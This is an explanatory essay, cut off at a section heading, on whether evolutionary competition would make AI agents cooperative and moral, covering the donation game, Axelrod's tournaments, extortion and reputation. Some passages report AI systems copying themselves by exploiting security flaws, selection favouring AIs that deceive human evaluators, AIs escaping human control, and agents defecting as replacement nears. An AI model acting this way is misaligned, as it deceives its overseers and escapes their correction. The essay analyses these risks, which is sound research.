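# Whether the evolution of cooperation would make competing AI agents morally good

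## The argument from evolution to good AI, and the game theory it uses

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how strategies spread through a population when the more successful ones leave more copies. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death, and economists and computer scientists later took it up. One of its best-known results is that agents that pursue only their own success can end up cooperating, because under some conditions they do better by cooperating than by cheating.

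Several writers have applied this result to artificial intelligence. They picture a future in which many AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, compete for computing power, money and users. They reason that competition made human beings kind and honest enough to live in large societies, and that competition among AI agents should have a similar effect. Some of them expect AI agents to become morally better than people. If they are right, good behaviour in AI could arise without anyone designing it.

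### The argument in its proponents' versions

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made an early version of the argument in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He argued that morality is like language, in that people are born with a capacity to learn a moral code and the codes themselves evolve. On his account, a moral code consists of rules that people obey against their own interest and common sense. The codes that last are those whose societies grow, win wars or attract imitators. Hall thought that the same process would work on machines, whose designs evolve much faster than animals do, and that robots with consciences would eventually appear and thrive. But he thought most societies of AIs would die off first, because their poor early ethics would make them waste their time fighting one another. He therefore wanted engineers to build consciences in from the start, and he expected the resulting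 machines to be better than their makers.

In a talk that appeared under the same title in 2007, Hall moved the argument from whole societies to individual AIs. Engineers already select machines by copying the designs that work and dropping the others. Once AIs help to design later AIs, an AI with a motive to get its own ideas into the next generation will have an edge over one that serves a human's notion of a good idea, so selection will push machines towards self-interest. Hall argued that self-interest would lead to morality, and cited tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs that cooperated came to prevail over programs that cheated. He called the pattern a "moral ladder". At each stage, the programs that do best are slightly nicer than the population around them, because they find one another and cooperate while the rest go on cheating. An AI that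 understood the ladder could skip the trial and error by publishing the part of its source code that sets its goals, which would show other AIs that they could trust it.

Hall expected four traits to survive however thoroughly AIs redesigned themselves: love of knowledge, self-interest, the ability to guarantee trustworthiness, and a long planning horizon, which encourages honesty because intelligent neighbours tend to discover lies eventually. He predicted that within 50 years AIs would be more or less the only truly moral creatures, and that people would learn their morals from them. But he also pointed out that the nicer programs from a late stage of his ladder do badly if someone puts them back among the cheats of an early stage. How nice an agent can be and still do well depends on its neighbours, so a population could presumably become less nice if its circumstances changed.

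Other proponents begin from morality as cooperation, the theory that human moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation. On this view, societies condemn theft and praise honesty because groups with those rules did better than groups without them. AIs that face the same problems might arrive at similar rules. The theory also implies that moral rules protect the members of a cooperating group, and it gives no direct reason for those rules to protect anyone else.

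*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom 2026, first posted in 2024) extends this theory to "super-AIs", AIs far more capable than people. Vallstrom starts with a forager who has more food than she can make good use of and shares it with a companion who found nothing. Later their luck reverses and the companion shares with her. Both survive, while in a pair that does not share, each forager dies when she finds nothing. A giver with plenty loses little by sharing, so cooperation should increase with wealth. Very advanced AIs would be wealthy, and any that meet the conditions for evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. They would also gain little from colonising whole galaxies, which might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations in a universe with room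 for many.

The absence of visible aliens is weak evidence for cooperative super-AIs, since it is just as compatible with there being no super-AIs at all. Vallstrom offers cooperative super-AIs only as a possible explanation. The foraging example pairs sharers only with sharers and hoarders only with hoarders. It omits mixed pairs, in which the hoarder would keep its own haul on good days and eat the sharer's on bad ones. Vallstrom also allows that an AI's solution to a cooperation problem could be more discerning and complex than those that evolved in biology, so an AI might cooperate only with those worth cooperating with.

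The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the version of this argument with the most explicit conditions in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. Millidge was responding to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which raised the fear that unrestrained competition destroys every value that does not help its holder to multiply. Millidge argued that humans have values even though harsh competition produced them. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who fought alone, so evolution gave people affection and kindness, which lead them to cooperate, and anger and envy, which lead them to punish those who do not. Cultures later turned these drives into abstract ideas such as justice, duty and charity. Many other animals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might well develop something similar. The argument applies only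 to a world of many AIs, because a single AI with all the power would need no partners. Its conduct would depend on the goals its makers gave it.

Millidge listed six conditions under which competition produces values that people would recognise, and then asked whether AIs would meet them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AIs might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any single agent | One agent may become far more capable than the rest |
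| Positive-sum interactions | Both sides can gain from a deal | Long-lived AIs, each fixed on one goal, may have little to trade |
| A need to prevent defection and deception | Many human values exist to stop cheating | AIs may read each other's internal states so well that cheating becomes impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cooperation pays among agents who meet again | No threat listed; AIs may well remember better than people |
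| Communication | Large-scale cooperation requires diplomacy | No threat listed; AIs may exchange internal states directly |
| Limits on computation | Agents that cannot work out every consequence rely on rules such as "do not steal" | AIs may be able to calculate, case by case, when defection pays |

AIs might also merge with one another, which would undermine the whole list because there would no longer be separate agents for game theory to describe.

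The limit on computation matters most for the question of moral goodness. Without it, Millidge said, AIs could still cooperate and build a recognisable civilisation, but they would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense. They would endlessly calculate the best time to defect, and might find that it is never. An observer could find it very hard to tell them from sincere cooperators. Millidge also thinks that AIs could cooperate far better than people do, partly through better monitoring and the ability to merge. Those two abilities also appear among the threats to humanlike values. A society of AIs could therefore become more cooperative than human society while having less of what people call morality.

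### The donation game

The donation game is a simple mathematical model of the foragers' situation. Each of two players decides whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, where b is larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Second player helps | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player helps | 2 | −1 |
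| First player refuses | 3 | 0 |

Game theorists call helping "cooperation" and refusing "defection". Suppose the players meet only once. If the second player helps, the first player earns 3 by refusing and 2 by helping. If the second player refuses, the first player earns 0 by refusing and loses 1 by helping. The first player therefore does better by 1 by refusing, whatever the second player does. The second player is in the same position, so both refuse and earn nothing, although each would have earned 2 if both had helped. A game is called a prisoner's dilemma when each player does better by refusing, but both end up worse off than if both had helped. Axelrod's programs played a game of this kind.

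In an evolutionary version of the game, the players do not need to reason. Each agent follows a fixed strategy, and its payoff determines its fitness, which is the rate at which copies of it enter the later population. An animal's copies are its offspring, while an AI agent's might be new installations of the same program or later programs that reuse its design.

The replicator dynamics describe how the mix of strategies then changes. Let x be the share of agents that always help, and let the remaining agents never help. Pairs form at random. A helper meets another helper with probability x, so its average payoff is f = 3x − 1. An agent that never helps earns 3x on average, and the average over the whole population, written f̄, comes to 2x. The share of helpers changes at the rate

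dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

A strategy gains ground when it earns more than the average and loses ground when it earns less. In a population that is half helpers (x = 0.5), helpers earn 0.5 each, agents that never help earn 1.5, and the average is 1. The equation gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so over a short step of 0.1 units of time, the helpers' share falls by about 0.025, from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent. From any mixed starting point, their share keeps falling towards zero, because an agent that never helps always earns 1 more than a helper. Selection in this game therefore steadily lowers the average payoff, which is 2x.

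The equation tracks only strategies that are already present. To determine whether a new one could take over, biologists use the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. A strategy is stable if it earns more against itself than any alternative earns against it. If the two earn the same, it must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Never helping is stable in the one-meeting donation game because it earns 0 against itself, while a lone helper in such a population earns −1. Always helping is not stable, because a helper among helpers earns 2 and a lone defector among them earns 3. A population can therefore be stable even when all its members would earn more if everyone helped.

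These results depend on agents meeting at random, meeting only once, knowing nothing about each other and being unable to change their behaviour in response to a partner's. If helpers met only helpers, each would earn 2 while non-helpers earned 0, and helping would spread. Hall's ladder, in which the nicer programs find one another, and Vallstrom's pairs of foragers both assume something like this. Whether competition creates or destroys cooperation depends on the environment, so a prediction about AI agents must specify which environment they will be in.

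### Whether AI agents evolve

This mathematics applies to AI agents only if natural selection acts on them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard test for this in 1970. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives its three conditions as variation (members of a population differ), heredity (descendants resemble their ancestors) and differential propagation (some kinds leave more descendants than others). The test does not require the population to be alive.

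Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will come to meet all three conditions. Systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old designs, and some spread through the market far more than others. In slides for a course, Hendrycks (2024) made the argument in three steps: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies. "Selfish" here describes effects and implies no ill will. His short version for a general audience, TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless. Hendrycks and Hall agree that selection will make AIs self-interested but disagree about the consequences. Hendrycks expects AIs to leave people out of whatever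 cooperation they develop.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to treating AI development as natural selection. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that a process in which people choose what to copy differs from selection in the wild. They compare AIs to domestic animals. An article on the website Human Progress defines domestication by control over reproduction. Breeders do not let dogs that attack people have puppies, so dogs became gentle. Similarly, companies, regulators and customers want AI systems that are obedient and helpful. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry concludes that people are currently breeding AIs to be the opposite of selfish. He uses the word "feral" only for AIs that might one day reproduce with no human control, and agrees that those would be dangerous.

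*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, drew much the same distinction. In "breeder" scenarios people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises without them. The three were less confident than Boudry that the distinction would hold. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argued that developers who select AIs for intelligence close "the very gap that enables human control", whereas breeding cattle for milk does not make them harder to control. Boudry replied that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. That comparison is limited, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can write software and act on other computers.

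The two sides also disagreed about who the breeder is. Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose makers have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and his co-authors thought this looked more like ecology than breeding, with hobbyists, platforms and attackers each favouring different traits. Boudry answered that it is still breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, he argued, and nobody would call those crops wild. He accepted that bad actors may breed harmful AIs, but attributed the harm to human intentions.

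In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that developers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare and catastrophic flaw. They also pointed out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other machines. They granted that this copying did not itself result from evolution, but thought it could open the way to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders, too, judged by outward traits for thousands of years. He added that deception in today's language models is only apparent, since whether a deployed model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

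That last claim is open to doubt, because developers do decide which models to build on, partly by evaluating them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a process in which AIs design their successors while people allocate resources among them. In the model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness beyond what its real ability contributes, selection favours both ability and deception, even though people still set the criteria. Boudry has a point that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving, but breeders can control only the traits they can measure, and retraining removes only the deception that companies catch.

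Most of this exchange is abstract, a complaint that Pilgrim and colleagues made about the whole literature, in which they include a 2026 paper by Ramsey and Tao as well as the papers by Hendrycks and by Müller's group. They built a small population of AI agents that meets Lewontin's conditions. Twenty copies of one language model answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Agents earned money for answers, and new agents with reworded versions of a successful agent's prompt replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a market that charged agents for each token, or fragment of text, they wrote, agents came to write about half as much and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The experimenters never told the agents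 how payment worked.

The experimenters supplied the three conditions themselves, so the experiment does not settle whether AIs evolve outside the laboratory. It does show that people can control the rules without controlling the outcome. Nobody in the second market selected for wrong answers, but long working and correct answers went together in this model, so charging for long working also removed correct answers. A market that rewards AI agents for closing deals could indirectly make them more or less honest in the same way.

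Human control may also weaken with time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models people who direct resources to AIs that benefit humanity. When everyone shares the benefit equally, selection favours people who leave others to provide the resources, so people face a problem much like the donation game. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) complain that regulators have no measure of when a system has moved from evolution directed by humans, as in breeding, to evolution outside their control. Boudry himself thinks some AIs will plausibly go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, but he expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses and no final catastrophe.

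If Boudry is right about present systems, their helpfulness comes from human choice, and the evolution of cooperation has little to do with it. The argument that evolution will make AI good would then apply only when AIs compete and reproduce on terms that people do not set. Hall recognised this in 2007, when he wrote that the pressure towards self-interest would begin once AIs design their successors. Both sides of the 2026 exchange regard uncontrolled evolution of that kind as a danger to prevent. The argument therefore depends on the circumstances in which people could do least to correct a bad result.

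### The steps of the inference

The inference from competition to moral goodness has five steps.

1. Selection acts on AI agents, so that the more successful designs leave more copies.
2. Selection favours cooperation among them. The one-meeting donation game is a counterexample, so this step needs some feature of the agents' situation that the simple game lacks, such as repeated meetings.
3. The agents hold cooperation as a value. They do not merely calculate that it pays for the time being.
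4. The cooperation extends to outsiders, meaning beings whom an interaction affects but who can neither reward nor punish the agents in it. Animals and future people are outsiders in most human dealings, and people could become outsiders in dealings between AIs.
5. Cooperation of this kind amounts to moral goodness.

Not all proponents commit to every step. Hall needs all five for his prediction that people will learn morals from machines. Millidge defends the second, doubts whether the third will hold for AIs with enough computing power, and has no firm answer on how people would fare. Vallstrom comes close to making the fifth true by definition, since on the evolutionary approach nothing is good or bad prior to the problems that cooperation solves. This makes the treatment of outsiders more important to the argument, and Vallstrom promises little about it. On Vallstrom's account, super-AIs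 would gain almost nothing from contact with humanity, and people would probably not blame them for having failed to help the Neanderthals.

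## Axelrod's tournaments: cooperation between agents that meet repeatedly

A player who refuses to help in the one-meeting donation game suffers no consequences. If the same two players expect to meet again, each can decide whether to help based on how the other has behaved. Biologists call helping those who have helped you direct reciprocity. Hall's moral ladder relies on it, and his evidence came from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

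### The two tournaments

In 1979 Axelrod invited scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it repeatedly. In each round, each program earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Fourteen programs entered. Each played a 200-round game against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would earn 200 each.

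The simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won with an average of 504 points a game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", by which Axelrod meant that they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds.

Axelrod published an analysis of these results and invited new entries. Sixty-three programs took part, and the entrants did not know how long the games would last. Each pair played five games, which averaged 151 rounds. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to the fact that it was nice, retaliated, forgave, and was easy for opponents to understand.

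Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a game, because it defects only after the opponent has. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) counted how many opponents each program in the first tournament had beaten. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) Tit-for-tat came last, having beaten none. It won the tournament on total points because both players tended to score well in its games, while aggressive programs did badly against one another.

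Axelrod then turned the second tournament into a simulation of evolution, which he described in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Over 1,000 generations, each program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score, and he added no new programs. Tit-for-tat led throughout. The program that had come eighth, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew at first by exploiting weaker programs but declined when those died out.

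Later researchers found that these results depended heavily on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a more elaborate relative won 31 per cent. When they added 209 newer programs, tit-for-tat did not reach the top sixteen. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports a 176-program tournament, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never came first.

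The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport, Seale and Colman split Axelrod's first field into three groups and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won in only 11 per cent of the 756,756 possible splits, but one of the eight nice programs won in 99.7 per cent, so Axelrod's evidence for niceness is more robust than his evidence for tit-for-tat.

### When reciprocity can resist defection

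In a 1981 paper, also called *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors. If two players have a chance w of meeting again after each round, their game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

In the donation game, two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, so each earns the benefit minus the cost, b − c, per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A player who always refuses gets help from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing afterwards, so it earns b. Tit-for-tat resists constant refusal if

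(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round must exceed one third.

| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Tit-for-tat against itself | Constant refusal against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |

A lone refuser does worse than the tit-for-tat players around it at w = 0.5, but at w = 0.25 it does better, and refusal spreads. Axelrod (1992) wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* that reciprocity can be stable if "the shadow of the future is long enough".

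The condition applies to a population in which tit-for-tat is already common. A population of refusers is also stable, because a single tit-for-tat player among them gives up 1 to help each new partner and gets nothing back. When players meet at random and w = 0.5, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than half the population already plays it. At w = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out that tit-for-tat can also spread if newcomers who play it arrive in a cluster and deal mostly with one another. At w = 0.5, a small cluster does better than the refusers around it if its members play at least a little more than a fifth of their games with each other.

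In a mixed field, defectors can win even when games are fairly long. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen entrants. Strategies that mostly defected became dominant once the chance of a game ending after each round reached about 10 per cent (w = 0.9). With the same payoffs, which were Axelrod's, an established population of tit-for-tat players could resist constant defection at any w above 0.5. Defectors do better in random fields because they can exploit many of the strategies there, which makes up for what they lose against reciprocators.

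### Errors and forgiveness

A well-known weakness of tit-for-tat is that a single mistake can disrupt cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players have been helping each other and one refuses by mistake, the other refuses in the next round, while the first copies its partner's earlier help and helps again. They then take turns helping until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both refusing. With b = 3 and c = 1, each averages 1 per round while they alternate, instead of the 2 they would get if both helped.

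Generous tit-for-tat, which the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund studied in the early 1990s, solves this by sometimes helping after a refusal. The probability of doing so must stay below 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here. At two thirds, a partner that always refuses receives a benefit of 3 in two thirds of rounds and so averages 2, the same as a partner that always helps. At higher probabilities, refusing earns more than helping.

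Nowak and Sigmund also studied win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. In the donation game, it helps if both players made the same move in the previous round. If two players use this strategy and one refuses by mistake, both refuse in the next round and then both help again. When b is more than twice c, a player who always refuses earns less against win-stay lose-shift than another win-stay lose-shift player would. With b = 3 and c = 1, the refuser receives help every other round and averages 1.5 per round, while two win-stay lose-shift players earn 2 each.

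But win-stay lose-shift also exploits partners who help unconditionally. If it refuses such a partner by mistake, it earns 3, which counts as a win, so it keeps refusing. The partner loses 1 in every round until another error occurs. A strategy can therefore sustain cooperation across a whole population and still exploit an individual that never retaliates.

### No strategy is safe from every invader

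Reciprocity can also fail even when no agent makes an error. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an agent that always helps behaves as they do and earns the same, so selection does not remove it. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by chance. Agents that refuse to help can then exploit them and spread.

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that when the chance of further rounds is high enough, some combination of rarer strategies can always undermine a common pure strategy. A pure strategy is one that involves no randomness. For example, a tit-for-tat population may include a few suspicious players, who refuse to cooperate in the first round and play tit-for-tat after that. An ordinary tit-for-tat player and a suspicious one take turns retaliating against each other. A player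 who retaliates only after two refusals in a row ignores the suspicious player's first refusal, and the two cooperate from then on. In long games this more tolerant player earns more than tit-for-tat, so its share of the population grows as long as suspicious players keep appearing.

The economists Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen extended the argument in *In and Out of Equilibrium I* (2016). They proved that in a sufficiently long repeated prisoner's dilemma, some new strategy can always drift into an equilibrium population without any disadvantage and make room for another that does better than the original population. Cooperation can therefore collapse, and it can also emerge among defectors. This conclusion is weaker when players make mistakes. Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes can make a strategy evolutionarily stable, because they expose differences between strategies that would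 otherwise behave identically.

Even a long period of cooperation among AI agents would be weak evidence that the cooperation was permanent, because the strategies in the population could be changing while the agents' behaviour looked the same.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some simple strategies can force an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to accept an unfair share, which many researchers had assumed was impossible. Press and Dyson called these strategies extortionate.

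The donation game gives a simple example. Suppose an extortioner always refuses after its partner has refused, and helps with probability 0.6 after its partner has helped. If the partner helps in a share y of the rounds, the extortioner helps in a share 0.6y. In the long run their average payoffs are:

- extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y
- partner: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

The extortioner earns three times as much as its partner no matter how often the partner helps. A partner that cares only about its own payoff does best by helping every time (y = 1), which gives it 0.8 and the extortioner 2.4. The extortioner therefore earns more than the 2 each player would get if both always cooperated.

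A partner that learns by trial and error will eventually give in. Press and Dyson argued that only a partner who understands that the extortioner might change its strategy has a reason to refuse, accepting a loss in the hope of better terms. Refusing won't win better terms if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer reconsiders it.

Extortion fares worse when strategies compete within a single large population. Two extortioners who meet earn nothing, so the strategy earns less as it spreads. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners still help cooperation to start. They can drift into a population of refusers because they earn no less than the refusers do, and unlike refusers they reward help. Win-stay lose-shift can then displace them. In the simulations, extortion persisted only in populations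 of about ten players or fewer, where a player can prosper by reducing its rivals' payoffs, even if it also reduces its own.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) identified a set of generous strategies, the reverse of extortionate ones. When a partner fails to cooperate fully, a generous player accepts the larger part of the resulting loss. For example, if full cooperation would give each player 2 and the partner ends up with 1.5, a generous player might accept 1. They found that these strategies could replace uncooperative ones of the same mathematical type in all but the smallest populations, and resist replacement themselves. A generous player scores lower than some of its partners but does very well with other generous players.

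The outcome changes again when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never face one another. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated two populations that adapted at different speeds. The slower one came to extort the faster one and took more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation. A widely used AI agent whose makers rarely change its bargaining strategy could similarly extort customers who keep adjusting to it. AI agents that learn quickly could also give in to an institution that never changes its terms.

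Experiments with people suggest that resentment offers some protection against extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* by Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), extortionate opponents outscored every person they played but earned less than generous opponents did. The participants refused to cooperate fully, even though this reduced their own earnings. But extortion did better than generosity in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), where the games were long and the participants knew they were playing a computer. People may see little point in punishing a machine, which would leave them more exposed to an extortionate AI agent than to an extortionate person.

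### The folk theorem

Extortion is one example of a much more general result called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. Each player can secure some minimum payoff without the other's cooperation, which in the donation game is zero. The theorem holds that if players are patient enough and the game is likely enough to continue, almost any division that gives both more than this minimum can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by departing from it alone.

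Suppose Ann helps Bob in every round and Bob helps Ann in every second round. Both know that if either breaks the arrangement, the other will never help again. Ann averages 0.5 per round and Bob averages 2.5. At w = 0.9, neither can gain by breaking it. Ann would prefer equal terms, but earning a fifth of what Bob earns is better than earning nothing. An arrangement in which both help in every round and earn 2 each is just as stable.

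Repetition therefore makes fair cooperation possible but does not favour it over unfair cooperation or mutual refusal, so other factors must determine which outcome occurs. Competition within one large population gives even-handed strategies some advantage, as the results on extortion show, because a successful strategy must eventually do well against copies of itself. Parties whose roles remain different, such as an owner and a worker, do not face this pressure.

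### Whether the winner is slightly nicer than its surroundings

Hall drew a stronger lesson from Axelrod's work. He first said that winners are slightly nicer than their surroundings "in many cases", but then advised AIs to be a little nicer than everyone else in any population. We can roughly test this by comparing winners' cooperation rates with the average rate for the whole field. All the figures below come from the tournaments that Knight and colleagues ran.

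| Tournament | Average cooperation rate | Winner's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's second tournament, rerun | 75% | 92% |
| The same programs, with 1% errors | 65% | 61% |
| 272 programs, without errors | 63% | 76% |

The winners cooperated considerably more than average when there were no errors, but the winner cooperated slightly less than average when there were. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) examined 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments and found that winners typically cooperated at about the average rate. More cooperative strategies tended to rank higher in fixed-length tournaments without errors, but lower in tournaments with errors. Among other things, they advised strategy designers to adapt to the average level of cooperation and to be "a little bit envious", meaning willing to outscore a partner.

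A high cooperation rate is also an imperfect measure of niceness. Tit-for-tat cooperates almost exactly as often as its opponents cooperate with it, so its 92 per cent rate mostly reflects how well it got others to cooperate. The winner of the 272-program tournament was one of several programs that computers had trained to play well. According to Knight and colleagues, these programs cooperated with strong opponents and appeared to exploit weak ones.

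Hall expected nice programs to find one another. At a 2004 tournament that allowed multiple entries, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that did recognise one another, but they colluded to raise the score of one member rather than being nice to programs in general. The team took the top three places, which Glynatsi and Knight describe as a victory for teamwork over reciprocity.

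These tournaments rank fixed sets of programs, whereas Hall was describing populations that evolve. The instability results are more relevant to evolving populations, and they count against the idea that such populations only become nicer. Unconditional helpers are nicer than tit-for-tat players and can spread among them, but their spread lets defectors return. Hall's claim therefore holds for some populations but not in general.

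### What changes with AI agents

AI agents could meet the condition on w more easily than people do, because a program that runs for decades and deals with the same partners may be very likely to meet each of them again. Perfect memory would let it tell millions of partners apart and treat each according to its record. But remembering a partner's distant past may help less than one would expect. Press and Dyson proved that in an indefinitely repeated game, a player with a long memory has no advantage over an opponent that remembers only the last round. By the folk theorem, longer relationships and greater patience also make more unequal arrangements stable.

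A known final round undermines this cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players do best by defecting in it. Cooperating in the second-last round then brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) gives the standard conclusion that mutual defection is then the only equilibrium. Real programs rarely apply this reasoning that far back, but many exploit the end of a game. In Axelrod's first tournament, two programs scored 600 against tit-for-tat's 595, exactly the scores produced by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. These two programs won more than half of the two-stage tournaments that Rapoport and colleagues later constructed. An AI agent that knows when its contract ends, or when its operator will replace it, has a similar incentive to defect near the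 end.

A large gap in power similarly undermines cooperation. The condition w > c/b assumes that each side can offer the other the same benefit. For a strong agent dealing with a weak partner that plays tit-for-tat, the relevant b is what the weak partner can provide. If helping costs the strong agent 1 and the partner can give back 3, the chance of another round must exceed one-third. If the partner can give back only 1.2, the chance must exceed 83 per cent. If it can give back less than 1, direct reciprocity gives the strong agent no reason to help, even if the two are certain to meet again.

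## Reputation: cooperation among agents that know each other's record

Direct reciprocity works only between agents that are likely to meet again. Many transactions among AI agents may be one-off, as when an agent buys something for its user from a seller it will never deal with again. People who deal with strangers often rely on reputation. They help those who have helped others, which gives everyone a reason to keep a good record. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from someone other than the one who was helped.

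### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled reputation as a score that every player can see. Each player's score starts at zero. In each round, one randomly chosen player can help another. Helping raises the helper's score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. A player's strategy is the lowest score another player can have and still receive its help. In one simulation, 100 players averaged 2.5 interactions each per generation, so the same two players almost never met twice. After 166 generations, every player's strategy was to help anyone whose score was zero or higher.

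A simpler version of the model gives an exact condition for cooperation. A player has a good record if it helped the last time it had the chance, and a bad record if it refused. Discriminators help everyone except players they know to have a bad record, and defectors never help. A player knows its partner's record with probability q.

Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator. Over one turn as helper and one as recipient, a discriminator pays c and receives b. A defector pays nothing, and receives b only when its partner does not know its record, which happens with probability 1 − q. Discriminators therefore do better if

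b − c > b(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, players must know more than a third of the records they need. At q = 0.5, a discriminator earns 2 and a defector 1.5. At q = 0.25, the defector earns 2.25 and does better. The condition has the same form as w > c/b for direct reciprocity, with the chance of knowing a partner's record in place of the chance of meeting again.

Players must also interact often enough, because others assume a new defector is cooperative until it first refuses to help. At q = 0.5, cooperation in the model requires an average of more than five rounds per generation. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in a larger population if the number of witnesses stays the same. When about ten players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20 over the long run, but only 18 per cent of a population of 100.

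### Why image scoring breaks down

Image scoring penalises every refusal to help, including a refusal to help a defector. In the example, a discriminator that refuses a defector saves 1 but gets a bad record. The next player that could help the discriminator knows about the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds a benefit of 3, so the expected loss is 3q. This exceeds 1 whenever q is above one third, which is also the condition for image scoring to work. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore help everyone, including defectors.

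As with tit-for-tat, unconditional helpers can then replace discriminators and allow defectors to spread. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scoring dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund saw the same sequence in their longer simulations, which cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection.

Mistakes make the problem worse. If a helpful agent fails to help once, the next discriminator refuses to help it and gets a bad record too. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd showed that such errors prevent image scoring from keeping cooperation stable.

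### The leading eight norms

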